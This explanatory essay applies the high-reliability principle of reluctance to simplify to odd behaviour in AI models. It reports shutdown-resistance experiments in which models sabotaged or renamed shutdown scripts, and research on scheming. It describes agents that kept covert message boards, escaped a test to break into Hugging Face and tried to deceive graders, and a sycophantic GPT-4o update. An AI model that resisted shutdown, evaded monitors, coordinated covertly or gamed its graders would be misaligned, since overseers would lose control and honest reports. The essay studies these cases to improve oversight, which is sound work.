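# Reluctance to simplify interpretations: a principle of high-reliability organizations applied to odd behavior in AI models

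## What the principle says and where it comes from

Reluctance to simplify interpretations is one of five principles that researchers drew from high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run complex, dangerous operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The standard examples are nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. People who follow the principle keep several explanations of an unexpected event open until evidence rules them out. The organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe popularized it in their management book *Managing the Unexpected*. Some AI safety writers now argue that AI companies should follow it when a model behaves oddly.

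### The Berkeley studies

The research started in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Weick, then at the University of Texas, joined soon after. Disasters such as the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways and the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had caught their attention, and they suspected that the way organizations worked had at least partly caused them. They looked for organizations that could easily have had a disaster but hadn't. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they wanted to know what allows some organizations to stay reliable all the time under demanding conditions.

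The researchers chose three organizations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, and managers from all three left feeling that they faced the same challenges. None of them could rely on trial and error to learn, because a single error might be catastrophic. The researchers used intensive case studies because, Roberts explains, interviews and questionnaires only work if researchers already know the basics of what goes on in a place, and they didn't yet.

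Roberts acknowledges weaknesses in the research. The field never settled on a definition of an HRO. Most studies pick organizations that the researchers already think are reliable, so they have no unreliable ones for comparison. The original team also watched only parts of organizations, such as flight operations on a carrier. The principles are therefore best read as describing what people did in some admired workplaces. We can't tell from these descriptions whether adopting the principles makes another organization safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems.

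### Five principles

In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld pulled the findings together in a paper, *Organizing for High Reliability*. Earlier Berkeley work had catalogued the conditions of reliable organizations. The 1999 paper, according to Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, an online guide to it, turned to what people in them do from moment to moment to keep small errors from adding up. The authors found five such processes, which became the five principles of the book:

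- Preoccupation with failure: people treat any lapse, including a near miss, as a possible symptom of trouble in the whole system.
- Reluctance to simplify: people distrust the first or most familiar explanation of an event and look for the details it leaves out.
- Sensitivity to operations: staff of every rank pay attention to the work as it is actually going, whatever the plan was.
- Commitment to resilience: people prepare to contain errors and recover from them, on the assumption that some will get through.
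- Deference to expertise: decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

(The 1999 paper called the last of these "underspecification of structures", and one can see why the name changed.)

Weick and Sutcliffe published *Managing the Unexpected* in 2001, with new editions in 2007 and 2015. In the second edition, they work through the case of a planned forest fire that got out of control. In the third, they give each of the five principles its own chapter, add cases from banking, museums and car manufacturing, and warn readers not to treat the principles as a checklist.

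### How a simplification hides a problem

Every organization has to ignore most of what its people see to get any work done. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary by the Finnish transport agency Traficom based on the 2001 edition, begins its account of the principle with this point. The issue is whether a simplified diagnosis makes people ignore something that will hurt them later.

When somebody notices an event and names it, the name puts it in a category with earlier events. People then use the category to decide who should look at the event, how soon, and what result would let them stop looking. Once they stop, the details that set this event apart from the rest of its category are effectively lost, since it is nobody's job to ask about them. This is why, in the 2007 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe describe people in HROs as worried, not comforted, when they "recognize" an event, because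 its surface likeness to an earlier one may hide a difference that matters.

A number can have the same effect as a name. In May 2000 the National Park Service planned to burn 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. The planners condensed slope, fuel, weather and nearby private land into a single complexity rating. The official in charge used a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that someone had wrongly posted online, instead of the Park Service scale of 1, 3 and 5. His judgments therefore produced a rating of low to moderate complexity, when the correct scale would have given moderate to high. The rating determined how many people had to be present or on standby, and he was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. Nobody redid the ratings on the day of the burn. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes. High winds and a dispute over who would pay for reinforcements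 contributed heavily, but the crew was also small from the start.

Weick and Sutcliffe accept that "when you organize, you simplify", and object only to doing it "casually or habitually or instantly". They advise people to choose what to leave out, and to say beforehand which mistakes they least want to make. For a planned burn, misjudging its complexity would be high on that list.

### Practices

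Much of the remedy is to have people with different viewpoints do the interpreting. The 1999 paper borrows the term requisite variety from cybernetics for the idea that a group needs as much variety in its viewpoints as there is in the system it tries to understand. People with different training notice different details, so a mixed group is more likely to catch the one that doesn't fit. This helps only if the group can settle its disagreements without discarding any member's observations.

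Adversarial review gives someone the task of attacking the accepted explanation. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program takes this further than most. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the program's leaders hold that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management must provide the critical examination itself.

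People can also split a coarse category into finer ones. Weick and Sutcliffe take their example from Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008 after lending heavily to people with poor credit. Kevin Jenne, a market research manager there, videotaped 80 hours of interviews with high-risk borrowers and repeatedly found that they did not understand their loans. Some thought the minimum payment was all they owed. It covered only part of the interest, the rest was added to the debt, and the monthly bill could later jump from $800 to $3,000. Borrowers who misread their bills pose a different risk from borrowers who understand them but are short of money, and the bank put both in the same category.

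Staff at Diablo Canyon, quoted by Traficom, reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced all the ways the plant could fail, and had not yet deduced them all either. These reminders address the two usual reasons for closing a case early. An operator cannot dismiss a strange reading just because nothing like it has ever led to harm, or because the safety analysis contains no such failure, since both the plant's history and the analysis are incomplete.

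### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit the left wing. On February 1, during re-entry, hot gas burned through the wing, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had sixteen days between the foam strike and re-entry to find out how bad the damage was.

NASA sorted problems into classes. "In-family" meant a problem that staff had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood"; "out-of-family" meant performance outside the expected range, or something new. Other labels determined what had to happen before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA chose one of these labels in October 2002, after foam struck a booster rocket on flight STS-112. The foam came from the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident. Photo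 analysts recommended calling the strike an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or prove it harmless before flying again. Managers instead assigned an "action", with a due date that slipped until after Columbia's flight. The rules did not require anyone to discuss an action at the next readiness reviews, and the review documents for Columbia's last flight contain no discussion of the October foam loss.

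Engineers first classified the foam strike on Columbia as out-of-family. According to a NASA (2013) case study, this classification triggered written guidance for coordinating NASA's engineers with its contractors' engineers. On January 20, however, a manager logged that the debris looked similar in size to the piece from STS-112. The board, in a section that Spaceflight Now reprinted as *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, interpreted this entry as an early attempt to bring the strike close to in-family. The two pieces were somewhat similar in size and source, but mission managers did not examine the fact that the STS-112 piece had hit a booster and Columbia's had hit a wing.

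Another simplification was to overlook the difference between parts of the wing. Heat-resistant tiles cover the shuttle's underside, while the wing's leading edge is made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels. Shuttles had often come home with damaged tiles, which ground crews repaired during the "turnaround" between flights. Managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as the expert on heat protection. His expertise was in tiles and not RCC, but nobody made that distinction. On January 24 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only". Don McCormack, who was relaying the engineers' findings, said it would. The strike does not appear in the official minutes of that meeting.

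The engineers also discounted signs of serious damage in their own analysis. Their model of tile damage, Crater, was based on tests with debris of around three cubic inches, and the piece of foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. The breach that destroyed Columbia was in one of the carbon panels. For these panels, the engineers had a formula calibrated on ice, which predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice, and they did no further analysis of the panels.

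Pictures of the wing might have settled the question. Engineers and managers requested them three times, and on January 22 NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take them, then withdrew the request within 90 minutes. The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which was hard to do without the pictures. When a colleague raised the idea with one safety official, the official said he had been told that the event was in-family and did not pursue it. On January 29 the head of NASA's space flight office accepted a military offer of imagery, but only at low priority, because managers had already concluded that safety was not at issue. Nobody took the pictures, and nobody asked the astronaut David Brown whether he had more film of the tank than the 35 seconds he had sent down, though the board concluded that he did.

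How much of this to blame on the labels is debatable. Ham also worried about the schedule and believed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the damage was bad, though the board thought a rescue or repair might have been possible. Dunbar and Garud, in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, argue that the strike was hard to categorize at the time because people were judging it by two standards, safety and keeping to schedule. In e-mails on January 22, senior managers did ask the right question, whether the foam had hit hard enough to lead to a burn-through, and even named the carbon panels as a critical zone, but little came of it. This seems to me the hardest fact to reconcile with explanations such as ignorance, since the managers knew of the alternative and let it drop once a familiar reading was available.

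The concern about hindsight is fairer, because foam had repeatedly come off in flight without disaster. But NASA's records also held a much more alarming precedent. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off Atlantis, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The shuttle's commander later said that a thick aluminum plate that happened to lie under the missing tile may have been all that prevented a burn-through. Columbia carried no robot arm on its last flight, but managers could still have compared its foam strike with the Atlantis strike instead of the milder case they chose.

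### Noticing, simplifying and drifting

Columbia also helps distinguish reluctance to simplify from preoccupation with failure, which is about noticing and reporting problems. Photo analysts found the foam strike the day after launch, telephoned senior managers and e-mailed a clip to hundreds of people. The mistake was in interpreting the strike, and more reporting of the same kind would not have fixed it.

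The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. It means the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed. The foam shed by the shuttle's tank is a clear example. NASA's original specification forbade the tank to shed debris in flight. Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after its first mission in 1981. When a large piece of foam came off in 1983, managers closed the matter once workers had repaired the tiles, and there is no record that anyone corrected the shedding itself. By 1993 managers were closing foam cases as "in-family". In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that many parts had problems on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out as a signal of danger.

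The drift was a 22-year change in how much foam loss people would tolerate, while the simplifying took sixteen days and concerned what one particular strike was. At NASA the two reinforced each other, since the years of drift had produced the comfortable category into which managers then put the strike. Either can also happen without the other. The New Mexico burn boss got his rating wrong by using the wrong scale, without any long decline in standards, and an organization could understand a hazard in full detail and still come to tolerate it. The two are easy to confuse because Weick and Sutcliffe write of people who have "normalized away" a disruption, by which they mean that people treated a single event as familiar, which can happen in an afternoon.

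## The argument that AI companies should treat odd model behavior as a signal

When a model does something odd, its developer has to decide what kind of event it was, as NASA did with the foam. The case for reluctance to simplify at AI companies has four premises:

1. Developers train models and do not write their behavior line by line, so nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail.
2. A rare odd output may be the first sight of a general tendency.
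3. Labels such as "glitch", "hallucination", "test artifact" or "reward hacking" (a model earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend) end the inquiry early.
4. Looking into odd behavior early is cheap compared with missing a serious fault.

If all four hold, AI companies have good reason to adopt the principle. Different writers make different parts of this argument, and hardly any of them cite Weick and Sutcliffe's principle by name when they do.

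### Who argues for it

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) listed all five principles and drew three lessons for AI. The first was that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization. The AI would watch its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Developers would build the AI from several different models, so that a critical error in one would matter less.

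The second lesson was to keep AI out of settings where the organization around it cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought a careful organization could cope with that by having people check every alarm, but an officer using face recognition on a body camera could not do so during an armed confrontation. The third lesson was that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and similar problems, and have the power to halt operations. These lessons mostly concern organizations that use AI, and a developer will find little guidance in them on what to do about a strange transcript from its own model.

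*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) says companies should treat near misses as data about the whole deployed system, including its tools, interfaces and human reviewers, and not as "isolated user anecdotes". It argues that the most consequential failures look like ordinary work and are spread over many components, so a single complaint rarely reveals one. It recommends easy reporting channels, protection for people who escalate a concern, and a routine for turning field reports into new tests. The paper cites Weick and Sutcliffe's book to support learning from weak signals but doesn't name reluctance to simplify. It also doesn't estimate how common the hidden failures are.

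Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most direct demand in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, calling on companies to investigate anomalous model behavior systematically and not let it be "absorbed into an existing risk category". Their demand closely resembles Weick and Sutcliffe's principle but is based on Vaughan's work. They compare AI development with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They worry that a company will grow used to a problem over years, under commercial pressure and with weak outside oversight. Their evidence for this drift includes safety researchers resigning and companies revising their safety policies, but they concede that it also fits organizations that are learning.

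*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites Weick and Sutcliffe's principle of reluctance to simplify by name. It proposes eight principles for safety research and connects reluctance to simplify to the seventh, under which researchers keep a running register of their assumptions, known unknowns and possible failure modes. In a trial audit, eight influential papers all scored zero on this seventh principle, though Navaie picked the papers and one person did most of the scoring. The eight principles cover how researchers support their claims about safety, so applying them to how a company handles odd model behavior extends them beyond that purpose.

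Other texts name the principle but use it for other purposes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) interprets it as splitting tasks into parts, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) uses it to organize AI agents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) present high-reliability organizations more generally as an example to follow. The principle and the demand to investigate odd behavior therefore appear in separate texts, and readers have to connect them.

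### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a small change in a neural network's input can cause a chaotic change in its output, and that testers cannot cover every condition. Navaie adds that a general-purpose model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails. But the premise establishes only that unknown failures exist, not whether a particular odd output is one of them.

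Premise 2 depends on the scale at which models are used. All copies of a model share the same learned parameters, and behavior that appears once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million. Navaie similarly argues that a 99.9% test score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

However, models are partly random, and a quirk in one prompt can produce an output that never recurs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that some imperfect behavior will occur by chance, so perfect behavior is the wrong baseline. One transcript can refute the claim that a model never does something, but showing a tendency requires measuring how often the behavior occurs and under what conditions. The premise therefore justifies only a second look at the behavior.

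Premise 3 comes from Weick and Sutcliffe's point about names, which *Sensible AI* (2022) also applies to the design of tools for explaining AI decisions. The labels used for AI behavior are broad enough to hide differences. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, counts ordinary misunderstandings as "misalignment" if the developer had to correct them, while many safety researchers reserve that word for a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Someone who saw only the label "control subversion" would imagine something worse than one case that *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, files under it: an email had mandated the web interface, but the agent assigned work through a programming interface, citing efficiency.

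None of these writers measures how often a label has led an AI company to stop investigating, so premise 3 is plausible but largely untested. Labels are also useful, because an engineer who hears "reward hacking" knows to check how the task was scored. They become a problem when people treat the label as a reason not to check.

Premise 4 is the weakest as it stands. It weighs the cost of one investigation against the damage from one disaster, but a company has to fund every investigation, including those that find nothing. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their account of Three Mile Island, where operators handled routine anomalies informally because treating each one as a potential crisis was unsustainable. Navaie also admits that documentation and independent checks are costly, and that a company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors. Navaie's answer is to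 require little of either for exploratory work and the most for claims that a company uses to justify deploying a model. A similar limit would rescue premise 4, which holds for anomalies that would be serious if the worrying explanation were true. A company therefore needs triage to decide which reports to investigate, in what order and how deeply.

### "The model is scheming" is also a tidy explanation

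The labels in premise 3 are mostly reassuring, but an alarming label can end an investigation just as early. Summerfield and colleagues use "scheming" to mean "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Scheming can explain nearly any bad behavior, and once people accept that explanation, they have little reason to check whether the instructions were confusing.

In the best-documented example, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* mentioned a possible "survival drive" in its headline, although Palisade's researchers had suggested several explanations, including ambiguous instructions. Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks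 Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and describes the models as subverting shutdown to complete the task.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, rebuilt the test to compare two explanations. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* asks whether the model was protecting itself, or whether it had two conflicting instructions, finish the problems and accept the shutdown, with no indication of which came first. The researchers began by reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. They then ran these variations, with 1,000 trials of each:

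- With no advance warning about shutdown, Gemini asked for the next problem, and so accepted shutdown, 7% of the time.
- With a warning that it must allow the shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. In the other runs it did such things as list the files, rename the shutdown script or try to remove the script's permission to run. Its reasoning in these runs always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.
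- When the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, compliance was 100%.
- When the researchers kept that prompt and added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, compliance was still 100%.
- When they went back to the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, compliance was again 100%.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 trials each. If these models had a strong drive to survive, the threat to wipe them should have brought back some resistance.

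Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. The successful prompt not only ranked the instructions but also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. Clearing up that misunderstanding may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%. The researchers conclude only that this environment is too confounded to show self-preservation, and they do not rule out a mild preference for it.

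"Ambiguous instructions" can also be too simple an explanation. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader objected that the warning had been fairly clear, and that someone taking a math quiz who had been told to let a visitor take their pen would not hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, as it did in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning. Another reader argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, the model did reason its way to resisting shutdown, and complied only because a sufficiently explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning.

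Clearer instructions also worked less well in Palisade's tests, and the reported figures for xAI's model Grok 4 are confusing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports shutdown resistance of 67% after one clarification and 2% after the strongest wording, while Live Science reports a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The instruction's placement may explain part of the gap, since Palisade found that models obeyed it less often in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. Even so, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

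Summerfield and colleagues find plenty of good practice in research on scheming, but they argue that many studies support their conclusions poorly. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this for a new phrase without asking how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been cueing his signs. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too often on anecdotes and has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. They add that many studies lack adequate control conditions or describe their results in terms of what a model "knows" or "wants". They call for more rigor because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

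They also suggest a control for the shutdown experiments. Researchers could put the same conflict into a harmless story, in which a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If models waver just as much over desserts, their wavering over shutdown isn't evidence of a survival drive.

Research on telling misalignment from confusion grew in 2026. *Model Incrimination*, a paper for that year's ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the premise that confusion can produce the same behavior as bad intent, and provides six practice environments for investigators. *Why Did My Model Do That?* concludes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was deceptive in one case because it was staying consistent with its own earlier behavior, which the researchers had constructed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects more cases in which a closer look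 changed the diagnosis. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences.

Harmless explanations of odd behavior have been overstated too. In the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of its authors regretted stating a conclusion about o3 too strongly, since the team could not see that model's full chain of thought. Some cases also remain worrying after the label applied to them is checked. Anthropic (2026), in simulations with models from six companies, separates harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from cases where it acts on motives of its own. Concern also doesn't depend on an invented story in the case Barkett and colleagues recount, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems.

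### Rival explanations and a test that separates them

An inquiry that avoids both mistakes starts with at least two explanations, one mundane and one worrying. The investigators work out what each explanation predicts will happen if they change one feature of the situation, and then they change it. *Why Did My Model Do That?* rates such changes to the prompt or environment as by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. Because investigators seldom know the true answer, it also recommends checking whether several unrelated methods agree.

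*AM-Bench* offers one way to make the explanations more specific. It scores whether an agent understood the situation and the consequences of its actions, and separately scores how the agent justified those actions. Several models, including GPT-5.5, showed partial reasoning more often than full reasoning when they misbehaved. An agent that didn't understand the consequences needs a different remedy from one that understood them and acted anyway.

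In the shutdown case, three explanations give these predictions:

| Explanation | Prompt ranks shutdown first | Model is also told it will be wiped | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong drive to survive | Some resistance | More resistance | Some resistance |
| Confusion over conflicting instructions | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
| Resistance helps finish the task, but a clear instruction outweighs it | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
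| Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% compliance | 100% compliance | 100% compliance |

The results are strong evidence against the first explanation but cannot distinguish between the other two, which agree in every column. More trials of the same kind would not help, and neither would a carelessly built new test. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting directives and accidental nudges often produce behavior that looks meaningful, and investigators end up explaining a flaw in their own setup.

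A reader of Google DeepMind's post proposed a test for which the two remaining explanations predict different results. Researchers would give the model its goal through extra training, so that the shutdown order had no other instruction to conflict with. If the model resisted only because it was confused over its instructions, it should now comply. If it resisted because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, it should still resist, and one of the post's authors replied that he would expect the resistance to be stronger.

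## What AI companies did with early signs: three cases

Researchers run experiments like these only after someone decides that an odd event is worth investigating. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three cases in which staff or users noticed something wrong early, but the company was slow to see what it meant. Both companies wrote these accounts after the problems had become public, and they had an interest in making their decisions look reasonable.

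### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

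In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the warning signs to the spring. By May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a server OpenAI provided for them to fetch software. In one of the first notes, on May 12, an agent asked whether anyone could upload a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

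On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, but a plausible one is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the staff expected signs of hacking. That would explain the scanning but not the messages, since OpenAI meant the agents to work separately.

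Heavy agent activity then caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. Responders who investigated the next day discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerabilities they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps made sense if the event was a security compromise. But it could also have been a sign that the models had learned to cooperate across tests and look for ways out, and would try again on a repaired server. OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time.

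Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model behind the new board had gone through training while the old board was running, so the early July repairs could not have removed whatever it had learned from that board.

OpenAI was also slow to recognize the attack as its own. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until July 20, after a new alert about activity on its own network.

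At least two groups inside OpenAI had therefore seen the message board before the repairs, a month apart. Neither observation seems to have reached the people who could have connected the two. Labeling the July event "security" probably contributed, because it was then sent to people whose task was to secure a server. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it acknowledges that new kinds of agent behavior don't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

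### A level rate that hid a trend

After the incident, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs that had produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI did not intend other agents to have, had risen sharply. These cases were rare enough that their growth barely changed the total, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the increase.

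Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a coarse category hiding something important, much as Washington Mutual's single category of risky borrowers did. But OpenAI separated the serious messages from the rest after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Finer categories would have helped earlier only if someone had been counting the messages in them. Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on coding agents that staff used inside the company and had paid less attention to research runs.

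The same review found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed parts of their environment that were out of bounds. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because it helped them finish the task.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI explains the behavior as reward hacking, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. It points to the difficulty of the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the board.

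METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This differs from the main motive given in OpenAI's report. Around 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success, for any task in the test. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. METR told Forlini (2026),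 for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had earned the flag.

The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes agents trying to alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automated graders. "Reward hacking" fits both, but they suggest different remedies. If the agents were looking for solutions, a company could block their access to them. If they were trying to fool the graders, they would have a reason to tamper with records even when there was no solution to steal. People use similar records to check what agents have done, though OpenAI reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

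METR's explanation has more direct support, because it draws on the reasons agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. But its evidence also has limits, because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

On July 28, a month before these findings, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether the agents had deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of training had produced the behavior. To find out, investigators would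 need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR's investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. Its team spent six days on site, focused on July 7 to 13, and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had pointed out beforehand that this would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, nobody has examined the incident without OpenAI's consent, and they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. The staff decisions of May and June matter most here, and the public still depends largely on OpenAI's account of them.

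### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and blocked ExploitGym. It is also extending its monitoring of chains of thought and actions, and aims to cover every model with access to tools, including models in training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

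OpenAI's pause rule is the most important of these reforms because, when people are unsure, those who want to carry on have to prove that the alert is false. Engineers on the Columbia mission, by contrast, had to prove a need before they could get pictures of the wing. The responders of June 27 could not have proved the alert false, since they had confirmed that the agents' activity was real.

However, the rule would have applied in June only if someone had ranked the alert as severe. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. It is also specifying which teams must take part and who may order a pause. Bringing alignment researchers and security staff into the same decision should supply some of the requisite variety that was missing in July.

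OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging about detection, but when a monitor detected the agents on June 27, the run continued. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found weaknesses in the current monitoring when they stress-tested it for three weeks that autumn.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

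A year earlier, OpenAI had ignored a much vaguer sign. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk with the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its staff's impressions, and it chose to launch.

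The testers' complaint could have reflected personal taste or a problem the tests did not measure. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The good scores were therefore not evidence against an unmeasured problem.

The favorable user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably pushed the model toward agreeable answers. OpenAI's user trials also rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in them whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers were in the best position to notice the problem because they judged the conversations by a different standard.

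By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. In effect, this gave testers' unease a formal role that it had lacked in April. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

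### Anthropic's overlapping bugs

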